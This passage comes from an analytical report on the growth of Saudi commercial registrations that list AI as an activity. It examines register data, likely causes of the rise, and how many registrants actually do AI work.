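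| Q1 2026 | 71,000 | about 1.89 million |
| Q2 2026 | over 71,000 | 1,918,512 |

The second-quarter figure for 2025 is from the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, and the one for 2026 is from Akhbaar 24's *71,000 new commercial registrations in the kingdom during the second quarter* (2026). The four quarters of 2025 add up to about 486,000, which matches the ministry's total for the year.

The fall from the first quarter of 2025 may be less steep than it looks. That was the last quarter before the new law ended separate branch registrations, so some of the 154,638 registrations were probably new branches of existing businesses. The second-quarter figures, both from after the change, show a fall of only about 11%. But the ministry issued more than 120,000 registrations in each of the last two quarters of 2025, under the new law, so the rule change cannot explain the whole drop.

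These figures give an estimate of how many registrations left the register in the first half of 2026:

- The ministry issued about 142,000 registrations (71,000 in each quarter).
- The total grew by about 58,500.
- About 83,500 registrations therefore left.

The losses were steady. The total grew by about 30,000 in the first quarter and 28,500 in the second, so the register lost roughly 41,000 registrations in the first and 42,500 in the second.

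This estimate of removals could be off by about 10,000 in either direction. The figures in Asharq Al-Awsat give a lower estimate of about 75,000. If "over 1.86 million" means almost 1.87 million at the start of the year, the total grew by less and removals were closer to 94,000.

Registrations left the register at an annual rate of about 9%, or roughly six for every ten the ministry issued. This rate is net of suspended businesses that became active again and includes branch registrations that owners merged into their main ones.

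Such mergers may account for part of AI's lead over the register. If owners kept cancelling about 39,000 branch registrations every six months through September 2026, the register would have grown by about 12% without them instead of 8%, which is still much slower than AI.

### Why would activity counts outgrow the total?

If each registration listed exactly one activity, the growth of the register would be the average growth of all activities, weighted by size. Activities growing by 14% to 52% would have to be balanced by others growing by less than 8%, or shrinking. There are three main ways to explain why the published activities grew so much faster than the total:

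- New businesses are concentrated in these activities.
- Businesses list more activities than before, either because existing businesses add some or because new ones start with longer lists.
- The ministry mostly publicises activities that are growing fast.

Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the ministry described the transport figures as a sign of growing opportunities for business and investment, which is closest to the first explanation. All three explanations could be true to some extent, but they have different implications for AI, because a laptop shop that adds an AI activity to its registration may not contribute to the economy what a new AI firm does.

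### Where did 83,865 registrations come from?

Transport and manufacturing are large enough to be useful for testing whether new businesses could account for the growth. Transport and storage gained 44,374 registrations and manufacturing gained 39,491, a total of 83,865. The two sectors made up a fifth of the register in September 2025, but their gains equal half to two-thirds of the register's growth over the next year.

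They also had to replace the registrations they lost. If their loss rate matched the whole register's 9%, they lost about 32,000 over the year and would have needed about 116,000 new entries in total.

Most new registrations are in sectors other than AI. According to Sharikat Mubasher, construction accounted for 67,132 of the 128,000 registrations issued in the third quarter of 2025. Gad reports that in the fourth quarter, construction accounted for 66,007 of 123,000, and wholesale and retail for 24,997. That left about 32,000 for all other sectors. According to Arab News, construction, trade, and accommodation and food services together accounted for about 53% of registrations in the first quarter of 2026. That left about 33,000 for all other sectors.

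If the next two quarters were similar, about 132,000 of the year's new registrations were outside those sectors. Transport and manufacturing would have had to account for 88% of them, leaving only 16,000 for technology, health, education, property, finance, farming and professional services. This is hard to believe, since real estate brokerage alone grew by about 8,500 registrations in the year to March 2026.

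This calculation is weakest for the third quarter of 2026, because the number of registrations issued is unclear. If the ministry issued 128,000, as it did a year earlier, transport and manufacturing would still have needed nearly three-quarters of the available registrations.

New businesses that mainly do transport or manufacturing are therefore unlikely to explain the growth. That growth is easier to explain if many of the 83,865 belong to businesses with another main activity. For example, a building contractor might list road freight because it owns lorries, or manufacturing because it makes its own window frames.

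The growth in activity counts would still overstate the growth in businesses if the ministry counted each new registration under every sector listed on it, because new businesses would be listing several sectors each. The contractor would then appear under construction, transport and manufacturing, and more than 132,000 new registrations could count toward the latter two.

### Other signs of longer lists

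Road freight, logistics services and port storage probably all belong to the transport and storage sector. Together they gained 46,693 registrations, but the whole sector gained only 44,374. If no registration listed more than one of the three, the rest of the sector, such as passenger transport and couriers, would have lost about 2,300 registrations. It seems more likely that some businesses list two or three of these activities and the sector total counts each business once.

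E-commerce registrations also sped up without a matching rise in new businesses. They grew by about 1,800 in the first quarter of 2026 and by about 6,600 over the next two quarters, although the ministry issued about 71,000 total registrations in the second quarter, the same as in the first. Existing shops may have been adding online sales, perhaps encouraged by inspections. The ministry made more than 144,000 visits to shops and online stores in the third quarter to check that they followed the rules, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. But many new online stores could also have opened that quarter, so the e-commerce figures are weaker evidence than the transport figures.

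Some counts are hard to explain unless businesses list activities freely. Arab News reports that at the end of 2025 there were 8,376 registrations for amusement and theme parks and 4,313 for operating vehicle charging stations. The first category may include small indoor play areas, but many of these businesses probably listed the activity as an option for the future.

### Does the ministry pick the fastest growers?

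The ministry chooses which activities to publicise each quarter, so it can feature whichever have grown most. In its notice for the second quarter of 2025, it listed AI, blockchain, big data and finance among the growing sectors, but it did not mention AI in the next quarter's notice. According to Saudi Gazette (2026), it highlighted AI again for the fourth quarter, along with cybersecurity, charging stations and healthcare.

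But the ministry also publicises slow growth. It named e-commerce as a growing sector in the third quarter of 2025, when e-commerce registrations were up only about 5% in a year, less than half the growth of the whole register. On 29 November 2026 it announced a 4% rise in commercial agency entries, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Commercial agencies in Saudi Arabia rise 4% to 9,300* (2026). These entries record the right to represent a foreign company in Saudi Arabia and are kept in a separate register.

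The ministry seems to choose activities mainly for their importance to Vision 2030, and many of those are growing fast. Selection also doesn't explain the growth of transport and manufacturing well, because they are whole sectors, not small activities picked from a long list. If each registration counted in only one sector, the rest of the register would have grown by just 3% to 6%, even though construction and trade receive most new registrations.

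Selection does affect AI's rank of eleventh out of 18, because the other 17 are activities that the government wants to promote. A full list would include barbers, grocers, restaurants and hundreds of other activities, many of which must have grown more slowly than the published ones. AI would probably outrank a much larger share of that list.

### New businesses could explain the rise in AI

The calculation for transport and manufacturing gives a different result for AI because AI has so few registrations. If AI registrations also left the register at a rate of 9% a year, about 1,700 left, and about 7,500 new ones would have produced the increase of 5,847. The ministry issued about 265,000 registrations of all kinds in the first nine months of that year, and perhaps 336,000 in the full year, so AI would need to appear on about one in 45 of the full-year total.

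In September 2025, AI appeared on about one in 95 active registrations. For the AI count to rise by 31% without any existing business adding AI to its registration, new businesses would have to list AI about twice as often as existing ones did. That is easy to believe in a year that the government named the Year of Artificial Intelligence.

The ministry's revisions to past counts also suggest that it dates AI registrations by when each business first registered. If so, the 31% rise comes entirely from businesses that joined the register during the year, though some of them may do very little AI work.

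### Which data would settle it?

The ministry could best separate the explanations by comparing the date each business first registered with the date it listed AI. Its register should already hold both dates, because businesses have to report changes to their recorded activities. If most of the year's new AI listings belong to businesses less than a year old, the growth comes mainly from new businesses. Otherwise, it comes mainly from existing businesses adding AI, like the laptop shop from 2021.

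The average number of activities per registration would show whether businesses are listing more activities. For example, if the average rose from 4.0 to 4.4, the count for a typical activity would rise 10% relative to the register, even if the kinds of business that open stayed the same. The ministry would need to give this average separately for new and existing businesses, because both could be adding activities.

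A table of registrations for every activity in September 2025 and September 2026 would show how much the choice of activities matters. AI's 31% growth would stand out if the median activity had grown by 5%, but would be close to ordinary if the median were 25%.

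## Who is registering for AI activity, and why?

Most AI registrations in Saudi Arabia are in Riyadh, and their geographic distribution closely matches that of software businesses. It is unclear how many registration holders are companies, young people, women or foreigners. The most likely cause of the rise is the spread of cheap AI tools since late 2022, which made it easier to start an AI business and more attractive to describe an existing business as one. The government's Year of Artificial Intelligence came more than three years later, after the period of fastest growth.

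### Where the registrations are

In June 2026, the latest month with a regional count, Riyadh had 13,926 of the 22,591 AI registrations, according to Gad. Makkah, the region that includes Jeddah, had 4,353 and the Eastern Province had 2,328. The other ten regions had fewer than 2,000 combined.

The table compares these shares with those of earlier years and other activities. The AI counts for 2024 and 2025 are those Arab News and Argaam reported before the Saudi Ministry of Commerce revised them. The software counts come from the ministry's *Custom Software Design and Programming See a Striking 12% Surge in Registrations* (2023).

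| Activity and date | Active registrations | Riyadh | Makkah | Eastern Province |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, June 2024 | 8,948 | 61% | 20% | 10% |
| AI, June 2025 | 14,409 | 62% | 19% | 10% |
| AI, June 2026 | 22,591 | 62% | 19% | 10% |
| Custom software, September 2023 | 9,072 | 61% | 21% | 11% |
| Logistics, June 2026 | 29,856 | 47% | 26% | |
| E-commerce, June 2026 | 48,497 | 44% | 25% | 15% |

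The regional split suggests that many AI registrants are software businesses, or at least businesses that open in the same places. Riyadh's share of AI registrations stayed at 61% to 62% while the AI count grew two and a half times. If shops and contractors across the country had been adding AI to their registrations, that share would probably have fallen towards Riyadh's share of e-commerce.

The 31% rise doesn't show whether the businesses are new. It could include start-ups as well as older firms, such as a Riyadh software company founded in 2015 that added AI as a registered activity last year.

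### Who owns them

In July 2025, for World Youth Skills Day, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce listed AI among the sectors where young people had driven growth. It said people aged 18 to 40 owned more than 474,000 establishments, and it reported 14,409 AI registrations, up 34%. But the AI figure covers registrants of every age, so it doesn't show how many are young.

The announcement also describes the 474,000 as 38% of all active registrations. That would make the total about 1.25 million, but a week earlier the ministry had put it at more than 1.7 million. The 38% must be a share of establishments only, which leaves out young people who own companies.

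Women accounted for 47% of all new business registrations in the first quarter of 2026, according to Arab News. That figure covers every kind of business, so women's share of AI registrations could be much higher or lower.

Establishments make up two-thirds of the whole register, but their share of AI registrants may be different. Founders who want partners or outside investors need a company, and they may be more common in AI than in retail, while a consultant who installs chatbots for local clients has little need for one. The split matters because an AI industry made up mostly of establishments would probably be very different from one made up mostly of companies.

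### What else they do

Arab News reported in September 2026 that computer programming and communication were driving the growth in AI registrations, alongside expansion in logistics and creative industries. The reference to computer programming and communication may only reflect how Saudi Arabia classifies AI, rather than the sectors registrants work in. The AI code is listed under computer programming, which belongs to the "information and communication" section of the UN classification, so every AI registration would count towards that section, whatever else its holder did.

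Logistics and creative industries are harder to interpret. They could be the main business of some AI registrants, such as a haulier that plans routes with AI or a studio that generates video. That would be good evidence that existing businesses are adding AI as a sideline. But they seem more likely to be other parts of the register that grew at the same time. The ministry publicises those as well as AI registrations, and logistics registrations of all kinds grew 25% in the year to June 2026.

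### Which causes came early enough?

An event that happened after growth was already fast can't have started that growth, though it may have sustained it. The next table shows the growth in AI registrations before and after four events. The calendar-year rates use the exact counts in Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI company registrations triple in four years* (2026), so the 2022 rate is 26% instead of the 25% that the rounded counts give.

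| Event | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | 26% (2022) | 43% (2023) |
| Headquarters rule for foreign contractors takes effect, January 2024 | 43% (2023) | 41% (2024) |
| Saudi Arabia launches Humain, a state-backed AI company, May 2025 | 41% (2024) | 33% (year to June 2026) |
| Government names 2026 the Year of AI, March 2026 | 35% (2025) | 31% (year to September 2026) |

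Growth sped up only after the release of ChatGPT. The other three events may still have raised the count, since growth might have slowed more without them, but none of them can explain why growth sped up.

### The Year of Artificial Intelligence

Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, approved the designation. It was meant to create "broad national momentum" around AI, according to Saudi Gazette. A campaign like this could raise the count by persuading people to start AI businesses or by reminding existing owners that they can list AI as an activity.

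In January, two months before the designation, the ministry had already announced a 34% rise for 2025. The campaign could have affected only the second half of the year to September 2026, which accounted for roughly 3,600 of the 5,847 extra registrations.

The campaign had little visible effect in that period. The count rose by 2,102 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 1,860 in the same quarter of 2025. If the campaign caused the whole difference, it added about 240 registrations, or 4% of the year's increase.

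The campaign's true effect could be larger if growth would have slowed further without it. If growth had slowed to 25%, registrations would have risen by about 4,700, and the campaign would account for the remaining 1,100 or so.

But a national year for AI should also have helped AI pull ahead of activities that had no such campaign, and AI's growth has slowed more than theirs. Growth in AI registrations fell by 22 percentage points, from 53% in the year to June 2024 to 31% in the year to September 2026. Over the same period, growth fell by 8 points in cloud computing (43% to 35%) and by 4 points in both electronic games (29% to 25%) and mining (18% to 14%).

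The campaign's clearest effect was on publicity. Okaz reported that the ministry marked the designation by featuring five years of AI growth in its first bulletin of 2026. People therefore heard more about AI registrations in 2026, even though registrations were growing at a lower percentage rate than in any year since 2022.

### Government purchasing

Government orders could lead businesses to register for AI activity so they can bid for contracts or work as subcontractors for the winners. Humain could also prompt registrations by passing work to smaller firms.

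One such order is public. Akhbaar 24's *Ministry of Commerce is first government body to adopt Nvidia B300 cluster for AI* (2026) reports that the ministry adopted a computing system from Humain in July to help with inspections, digital services and the analysis of market data. The ministry therefore both counts AI businesses and buys from one. But Humain is a large state-backed supplier, so the order gave a two-person firm little reason to register unless Humain needed its help.

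If government orders were the main cause, AI registrations should have grown fastest in Riyadh, where the ministries are. They didn't. Between the counts published in mid-2025, just after Humain's launch, and those published in mid-2026, AI registrations rose 56% in Riyadh and 55% in both Makkah and the Eastern Province. (These rates are higher than the official 33% because the ministry later revised the 2025 total.)

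This test isn't conclusive, since a firm in Jeddah can supply a ministry in Riyadh. Ministries were also buying technology long before Humain existed, and those purchases may have contributed to the growth in 2023 and 2024. A better test would be to match the winners of government AI contracts against the register and see how many were new AI registrants.

### Grants, accelerators and loans

Support programmes can raise the number of AI registrations if they only accept registered businesses. A lender or an accelerator, which gives start-ups a few months of training and often some investment, might expect applicants to have a registration that matches their product.

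Such programmes probably have too few places to explain much of the rise on their own. A programme that took 200 AI firms a year (an invented number) would account for 3% of the latest increase. If unsuccessful applicants also registered, and there were ten applicants for each place, the same programme could lead to 2,000 registrations, a third of the increase. Many of those businesses might have no money and no customers.

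If support programmes were the main cause, registrations would bunch around application deadlines, and many registrants would be young companies. The published counts are quarterly and don't give the age or legal form of AI businesses, so they can't confirm or rule out either pattern. Support programmes are a plausible cause, but there is very little evidence either way.

### Rules that draw in foreign companies

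Since January 2024, Saudi government agencies have generally been unable to give contracts to foreign companies without a regional headquarters in the kingdom. The rule gives foreign technology firms a strong reason to set up and register there.

Foreign entry has grown quickly. Gad's *Saudi Arabia grants over 16K investment licenses in H1-26* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Investment issued 9,018 licences in the second quarter of 2026, up 252% from a year earlier. About 66% went to construction, manufacturing, and wholesale and retail trade. All other sectors together received roughly 3,100, more than enough to account for the rise of about 1,500 in AI registrations that quarter.

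AI registrations have not kept pace with investment licences. The ministry issued 9,851 licences in the third quarter, up 111%, according to TradeArabia's *Saudi investment licences more than double to 9,851 in Q3* (2026). The quarterly increase in AI registrations was only about 13% larger than a year earlier.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much foreign firms could have contributed:

- The Ministry of Investment issued 5,184 more licences in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.
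- The AI count rose by about 240 more than it had a year earlier.
- If foreign investors were behind all 240, fewer than one in 20 of the extra licences led to an AI registration.
- At the same rate, the quarter's 9,851 licences would have produced about 460 AI registrations, or just over a fifth of the increase.

This assumes that Saudi-owned businesses added as many AI registrations as the year before, and that foreign firms register soon after getting a licence. If either assumption is wrong, the foreign share could be higher. Still, foreign companies are probably a minor cause rather than the main one, because AI growth was already 43% in the year before the headquarters rule and Riyadh's share of registrations has not risen since.

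### Cheaper and easier AI tools

Before ChatGPT, an AI business usually needed people who could train a model. Now a small firm can build a product on a model from OpenAI or another developer and pay based on usage. Someone with modest technical skills can sell a customer-service chatbot to a clinic or set up document search for a law firm. This lowers the cost of starting an AI business, so more people are likely to register one.

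Of all the causes, this one best fits the timing. The number of AI registrations rose about twice as much in 2023 as in 2022. Registrations for custom software rose only 12% in the year to September 2023, from 8,070 to 9,072, so there was no general software boom at the time.

Demand for AI has grown as well. The General Authority for Statistics found that 33.1% of Saudi businesses used AI in 2025, up 20% from the year before, according to Scene Now Saudi's *AI Adoption Among Saudi Businesses Climbed to 33.1% in 2025* (2026). That implies about 28% in 2024. Use was highest in information and communications, at 61.1%, followed by finance and insurance at 52.9% and education at 51%. Some of these businesses need a local supplier, but many can subscribe to a foreign chatbot instead.

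The main weakness in this explanation is the data for 2022, which the ministry worked out later. If the ministry dates AI registrations by when each business first registered, some businesses in the 2023 count may not have listed AI until 2025. The faster growth in 2023 would then be partly due to the many businesses of all kinds that opened that year.

New registrations boomed soon after, with the ministry issuing 121,521 in the second quarter of 2024, up 78% from a year earlier, according to Arab News. This would have raised the count for almost any activity. But AI grew faster than all seven other activities in the same article, whose growth ranged from 18% for mining to 43% for cloud computing, so something more specific to AI probably also contributed.

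Another test is to check whether the number of AI businesses also began growing faster in other countries in 2023, since the same tools became available almost everywhere. If growth sped up only in Saudi Arabia, that would suggest a cause specific to the country.

### The wish to look like an AI business

Some owners may list AI mainly to make their business look modern. Customers may prefer a marketing agency that offers AI, and investors may take more interest in the agency. Listing the activity costs little compared with hiring an engineer, so even a small chance of winning extra work could justify it.

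Image explains the timing as well as easier tools do, because ChatGPT also made AI fashionable. If easier tools were the main cause, most new registrants would have an AI product or service to sell. If image were the main cause, many would carry on as before, and they would often list AI alongside other fashionable technologies.

Registrations for virtual and augmented reality provide some evidence for the second pattern. Arab News' *Saudi business sector surpasses 1.7m registrations* (2025) reports 10,492 of them in September 2025, up 59% from 6,597 a year earlier. No product had suddenly made virtual reality cheap and popular, as ChatGPT had for AI, and the government had not given it a national year. It seems unlikely that more than 10,000 Saudi businesses were doing much virtual reality work. More likely, many had picked it from the list of activities along with AI and other technologies.

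The 59% growth figure for virtual reality may be too high, because the ministry reported growth of only 29% for all of 2025. Even at the lower rate, virtual reality registrations grew almost as fast as AI registrations that year.

The ministry's upward revisions to past AI counts also suggest that older businesses have been adding AI to their registrations. Some may want to look modern, while others may be software firms that have really moved into AI. Many owners probably have both reasons. The owner of the laptop shop, for example, may hope to sell AI tools and also like having "artificial intelligence" on the shop's website.

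### The government's explanation

Officials usually attribute the growth in AI registrations to digital transformation, economic diversification and entrepreneurship. Al-Eqtisadiah gave these reasons on 24 November without attributing them to the ministry or offering evidence beyond the registration counts. Its 4 November overview included figures for the digital economy and the technology sector's revenue, but these were for 2024 and covered far more than AI.

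Digital transformation has the best support of the three, because surveys show more businesses are using AI. It is also the most similar to the explanation based on cheaper tools.

Each new AI business makes the economy slightly more diverse, so diversification is partly a description of the rise in registrations. It could also be a cause, if growth outside the oil industry is creating customers for AI firms. But non-oil activity grew 4.9% in 2025, according to official figures in Al-Eqtisadiah's overview, while AI registrations grew 35%. General economic growth can therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

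Entrepreneurship would be a good explanation if most AI registrations belonged to people starting their first business. The ministry could check this from its own records, but hasn't done so. Its 2025 announcement about young owners came closest, but it used the AI total for all ages.

Middle East AI News makes a stronger claim for government policy, taking the growth as a sign that the private sector is responding to the state's AI strategy. It also describes growth as accelerating every year, but this is true only of the number of registrations added. Saudi Arabia launched the strategy in 2020, and growth in 2022 was still only 26%. The strategy may have helped businesses take advantage of the new tools, but it doesn't explain why growth sped up in 2023.

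## How many of the registered businesses do AI work?

Perhaps 3,000 to 9,000 of Saudi Arabia's 24,693 AI registrations belong to businesses that do AI work, meaning customers pay them to build, adapt or install AI systems. This is a rough estimate because the Ministry of Commerce does not publish a count. Only a few dozen companies have official recognition for an AI product, but many small firms do AI work without seeking recognition.

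### Accredited and selected firms

The narrowest official count comes from the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government's AI agency. It has granted Saudi companies more than 50 accreditation certificates for developing AI-based products, Saudi Gazette reports. That is about one certificate for every 500 AI registrations. Each certificate is good evidence of a real product, but the count leaves out companies that haven't sought one, and a business that installs other firms' products may have nothing to certify.

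Counts from start-up programmes are even smaller. Pillai's *Saudi Arabia Selects 10 Startups for DISAI 2026* reports that ten start-ups won places in the 2026 round of Design in Saudi Arabia with AI, a programme backed by the chip company Qualcomm and the state oil company Aramco. The programme also covers industrial sensors and wireless technology, so some of the ten may do little AI work. The organisers set the number of places, so it doesn't show how many AI start-ups Saudi Arabia has.

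Counts of start-ups that have raised money are similarly limited because they leave out businesses funded only by sales, as most small service firms are.

### More AI registrations than technology firms

Business statistics give a better idea of the maximum number of businesses doing AI work. Saudi Arabia had 13,859 active enterprises in the whole information and communication sector in 2024, according to *Information and communication*, a page on DataSaudi, the Ministry of Economy and Planning's statistics site. The sector includes telecoms, publishing, broadcasting and all kinds of software, but its total is still lower than the 14,585 AI registrations that Middle East AI News reports for that year.

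So even if every technology, media and telecoms firm in the country had held an AI registration, about 700 would have been left over. The rest of the explanation must be some mixture of the following:

- Some AI registrations belong to businesses that are not operating.
- Some belong to businesses in other sectors, such as the laptop shop, which statisticians would class as retail.
- The statistics miss some very small firms.

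The last of these is probably not the main reason. An older DataSaudi series counted 5,637 establishments in the sector in 2018, and 69% of them had fewer than five employees. Official statistics therefore include tiny firms, though they may miss people who work alone.

Wage data support the same conclusion. Micro enterprises, the smallest size class, spent 621.7 million riyals on employees across the sector in 2024. Divided equally among the 14,585 AI registrations, that would pay for one employee each at about 3,550 riyals ($950) a month and leave nothing for other small software, media or telecoms firms. Many AI registrants must have no employees, unless they are larger firms or belong to another sector.

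The official survey of AI use narrows the range further. In 2025, 61.1% of information and communication businesses used AI. A firm that doesn't use AI is very unlikely to sell it, so the share of firms in the sector that supply AI is very unlikely to exceed that figure and is probably lower.

The number of active enterprises in the sector grew by about 16% a year between the 2018 and 2024 counts, which use slightly different units. At that pace, the sector would have had about 18,000 active enterprises by September 2026. Of these, 61.1% is about 11,000, which equals 45% of the AI registrations.

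The sector probably has far fewer than 11,000 AI suppliers, because that figure includes businesses that only use AI, such as a publisher that drafts articles with a chatbot. But AI use has probably risen since 2025, and some suppliers belong to other sectors, such as management consulting.

### What factories show about the register

Manufacturing offers a check on how registrations relate to working businesses, because a different ministry counts the factories.

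| Measure | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Active registrations for manufacturing | September 2026 | 255,188 |
| Manufacturing enterprises with a social insurance file | 2024 | 120,214 |
| Factories, including those under construction | April 2026 | 13,660 |
| Factories in production | End of 2025 | 10,394 |

The registration count is from Al-Eqtisadiah. The number of factories in production comes from the Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources' annual report, which Okaz says also listed 2,552 factories under construction, for a total of 12,946. (Muhsen, in a report carried by Zawya, gives 2,406 under construction, but only Okaz's figure adds up to the total.)

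Zawya reports that the total had reached 13,660 by the end of April 2026. If about 80% of those were in production, as they were at the end of 2025, Saudi Arabia had about 11,000 working factories, or one for every 23 manufacturing registrations.

The other 22 are not necessarily empty. Monshaat's *Manufacturing*, a page from the government's small-business agency, counts 120,214 manufacturing enterprises in 2024 using social insurance files, which employers need for their staff. About 80% were micro enterprises, which averaged 2.6 employees.

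Most of these businesses are real but are not factories. Manufacturing enterprises had 1,519,438 employees in 2024, and Argaam's *9,991 plants operating in Saudi Arabia by Q4 2024* (2025) puts the workforce of the operating factories at around 980,000. The remaining enterprises, about 110,000 of them, have some 540,000 employees, or roughly five each. They probably include many bakeries, tailors, carpenters and metal workshops, which the international classification counts as manufacturing. The classification also counts repairers, and Monshaat's *Repair and installation of machinery and equipment* lists 303 fast-growing enterprises in that line of work.

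About 4% of manufacturing registrations therefore have a working business behind them if only factories count, and roughly 60% do if any employer counts. The second figure compares the 120,214 enterprises with about 190,000 registrations at the end of 2024. That registration count is an estimate, which assumes registrations had been growing at their current 18% a year.

The insurance files also show that the number of manufacturing enterprises rose by about 34,000 in 2024, and that micro enterprises accounted for 88% of the increase. This weakens the case that manufacturing registrations are growing mainly because contractors and shops are adding manufacturing to their listed activities. It suggests that many are new, very small businesses, unless the insurance records copy each firm's sector from the register.

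### Why AI may differ from manufacturing

There is no count of AI businesses comparable to the industry ministry's count of factories. A factory needs an industrial licence, and about four-fifths of those in the ministry's count were in production at the end of 2025, so being in that count is a much stronger sign of real activity than being in the commercial register.

Even a licensed business takes time to start operating. From April to July 2026 the ministry issued 1,392 industrial licences and 690 factories began production, according to figures from Zawya for April and from Al-Eqtisadiah's *Industrial licences in Saudi Arabia rise 20% in July* (2026) for May to July. Most of the factories that opened were not the ones that had just received licences, and Al-Eqtisadiah cautions that a newly licensed project may not start work in the same month.

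An AI business can start much faster. One person with a laptop and a subscription to a model could have a paying customer within a week of registering, so fewer AI registrations should belong to businesses that haven't opened yet. But because starting costs so little, an owner can also easily list AI and do nothing about it. The owner may have nothing connected with AI, unlike a carpenter who lists manufacturing and probably already owns a saw.

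Social insurance files would also miss a larger share of AI businesses than of manufacturers, because an owner can make a living from software work without hiring anyone. Suppose the ministry matched AI registrations to insurance files and found that 30% had employees. The share doing AI work could be higher, because some owners work alone, or lower, because some of the businesses with employees would be laptop shops rather than AI businesses.

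### How many registrations become lasting businesses?

The best-known research on this question comes from the United States. For its Business Formation Statistics, the Census Bureau links applications for the tax number that employers need to payroll records and looks for a first wage payment within one or two years. In its monthly releases in 2024, the bureau projected that fewer than one in ten applications would lead to a business with a payroll within a year.

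The Census Bureau also identifies "high-propensity" applications, which are more likely to become businesses with employees. They include applications from corporations and from owners who state when they will first pay wages. A Saudi AI count made up mostly of companies would therefore probably include more employers than one made up mostly of establishments.

The American rate doesn't apply directly to Saudi Arabia because it measures new applications, many of them from people who never meant to hire anyone. The Saudi count covers registrations still in force, after some failed businesses have dropped out. About four in five American businesses have no employees, and many of those are consultants and tradespeople with plenty of work.

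Even among businesses that do start, many soon close. About a fifth of new private workplaces in the United States shut within a year and about half within five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Saudi data imply much faster losses, at least among small manufacturers. Monshaat tracked the micro enterprises of 2016 through 2020. By then, 10,255 were still micro and 789 had grown into a larger size class. The 789 were 1.76% of the original group, so the group had about 44,800 enterprises, and only about 25% of them were still operating four years later.

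That is a loss of about 30% a year. The rate may be unusually high because the period includes the first year of the pandemic, and because a business that changed its insurance file number might appear to have closed. But it is more than three times the rate at which registrations of all kinds left the commercial register in the first half of 2026, which was about 9% a year. Registrations may therefore stay on the register well after the businesses have closed.

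If 30% of AI businesses close each year and 9% of AI registrations leave the register, 77% of the registrations still in force after one year would belong to a business that is still operating, and 46% would after three years. AI registrations are fairly young, since about 41% of the current total has been added since the end of 2024. If we estimate their ages from the yearly AI counts, about 55% of all AI registrations would belong to a business that is still operating.

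This figure is close to the 60% for manufacturing, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures rely on Monshaat's data on manufacturers. Neither figure shows whether an active business does any AI work.

### Businesses that overstate their AI

Some businesses describe themselves as AI companies but have little AI, a practice often called "AI washing". For *The State of AI* (2019), the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI was an important part of what they offered. Some of the start-ups had not called themselves AI companies, but databases or journalists had.

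In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The two firms agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to make AI-driven investment predictions, but the commission found that it had not.

Nate, an American shopping app whose founder raised more than $40 million from investors, is a more extreme case. US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that the founder had advertised AI that completed purchases automatically, while workers in the Philippines did most of the work by hand.

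These cases show that people will overstate their AI when customers or investors reward it. They are little help in estimating how often this happens, because regulators pursue only a few firms. MMC Ventures' 40% figure is more useful for that, but the study predates ChatGPT. A software firm can now add a real AI feature in an afternoon by paying for access to a model, so start-ups with no AI at all are probably rarer today. It is harder to determine how much of a product depends on AI.

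Registration is also a much weaker claim than a pitch to investors, because an owner can honestly list AI as something the business might do one day. The share of real AI businesses is therefore likely to be smaller among AI registrants than it was among the European start-ups.

### Consultants and small integrators

Start-up lists and official certificates arguably understate AI work by a wide margin. A hypothetical former bank analyst in Jeddah might register an establishment, set up document search for three law firms using a foreign developer's model, and earn a decent living. With no staff, outside investors or product to certify, the analyst would not appear in any database of start-ups. But the law firms would be paying for AI work, and the AI registration would describe the business accurately.

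There could easily be thousands of local integrators, which combine existing products into a working system for a customer without developing any new technology. About a third of Saudi businesses used AI in 2025, and many small ones would need help to connect it to their own records or to get it working well in Arabic. Manufacturing has about 12 enterprises for every operating factory, which suggests how misleading a strict definition can be.

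The weight this argument deserves depends on what the count is for. A count meant to show whether small firms can get local help with AI should include the analyst. The 50 or so certificates are a better measure of whether Saudi Arabia is developing its own AI technology, though they miss firms that never applied.

Saudi businesses can also do AI work without an AI registration, so the number of registrants doing it is not the national total. A bank, for example, does not need an AI registration for its in-house AI team.

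### A rough estimate

The estimate of 3,000 to 9,000 businesses has two steps. The first is to estimate how many AI registrations have an operating business behind them. Manufacturing figures suggest that about 60% do, or 14,800 registrations.

The second step is to estimate the share of those businesses that do paid AI work. The European study gives a reasonable upper figure of 60%, since its start-ups already had a reputation as AI companies. The lower figure of 20% is a guess, meant to allow for laptop shops, marketing agencies and others that list AI among many activities.

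| Share of operating businesses that do AI work | Businesses doing AI work | Share of all AI registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 3,000 | 12% |
| 40% | about 5,900 | 24% |
| 60% | about 8,900 | 36% |

The whole range is below the limit of about 11,000 from the survey of AI use, so the two approaches are at least compatible. The estimate would be too low if many one-person consultants operate without a social insurance file, because the 60% in the first step leaves them out. It would be too high if businesses speculatively list AI much more often than they do manufacturing.

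The government could find out how many AI registrants run operating businesses by matching the registrations with social insurance and value-added tax records. However, businesses with sales below 375,000 riyals a year do not have to register for the tax.

A small survey would be even more useful. The Ministry of Commerce could ask each of 400 randomly chosen AI registrants for one recent invoice for AI work. If nearly all of them replied, the estimated share doing AI work would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Registrants the ministry could not reach would also be informative, since many of them would probably have stopped trading.

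## How large is the economic activity behind the registrations?

Saudi Arabia's AI market is probably growing fast, but it is tiny compared with the country's digital economy. A US government forecast put Saudi spending on AI at about 3 billion riyals (just over $800 million) in 2025, when the digital economy was worth roughly 750 billion riyals. Much larger sums are going into data centres, mostly through a few big companies that barely affect the registration count.

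### What the digital economy includes

The headline of Jambi's November article linked the 31% rise to an expanding digital economy. The digital economy made up 16.0% of GDP in 2024, up from 15.6% in 2023, according to the latest figures from the statistics authority, GASTAT (*Digital economy’s share of Saudi Arabia’s GDP reaches 16.0% in 2024*).

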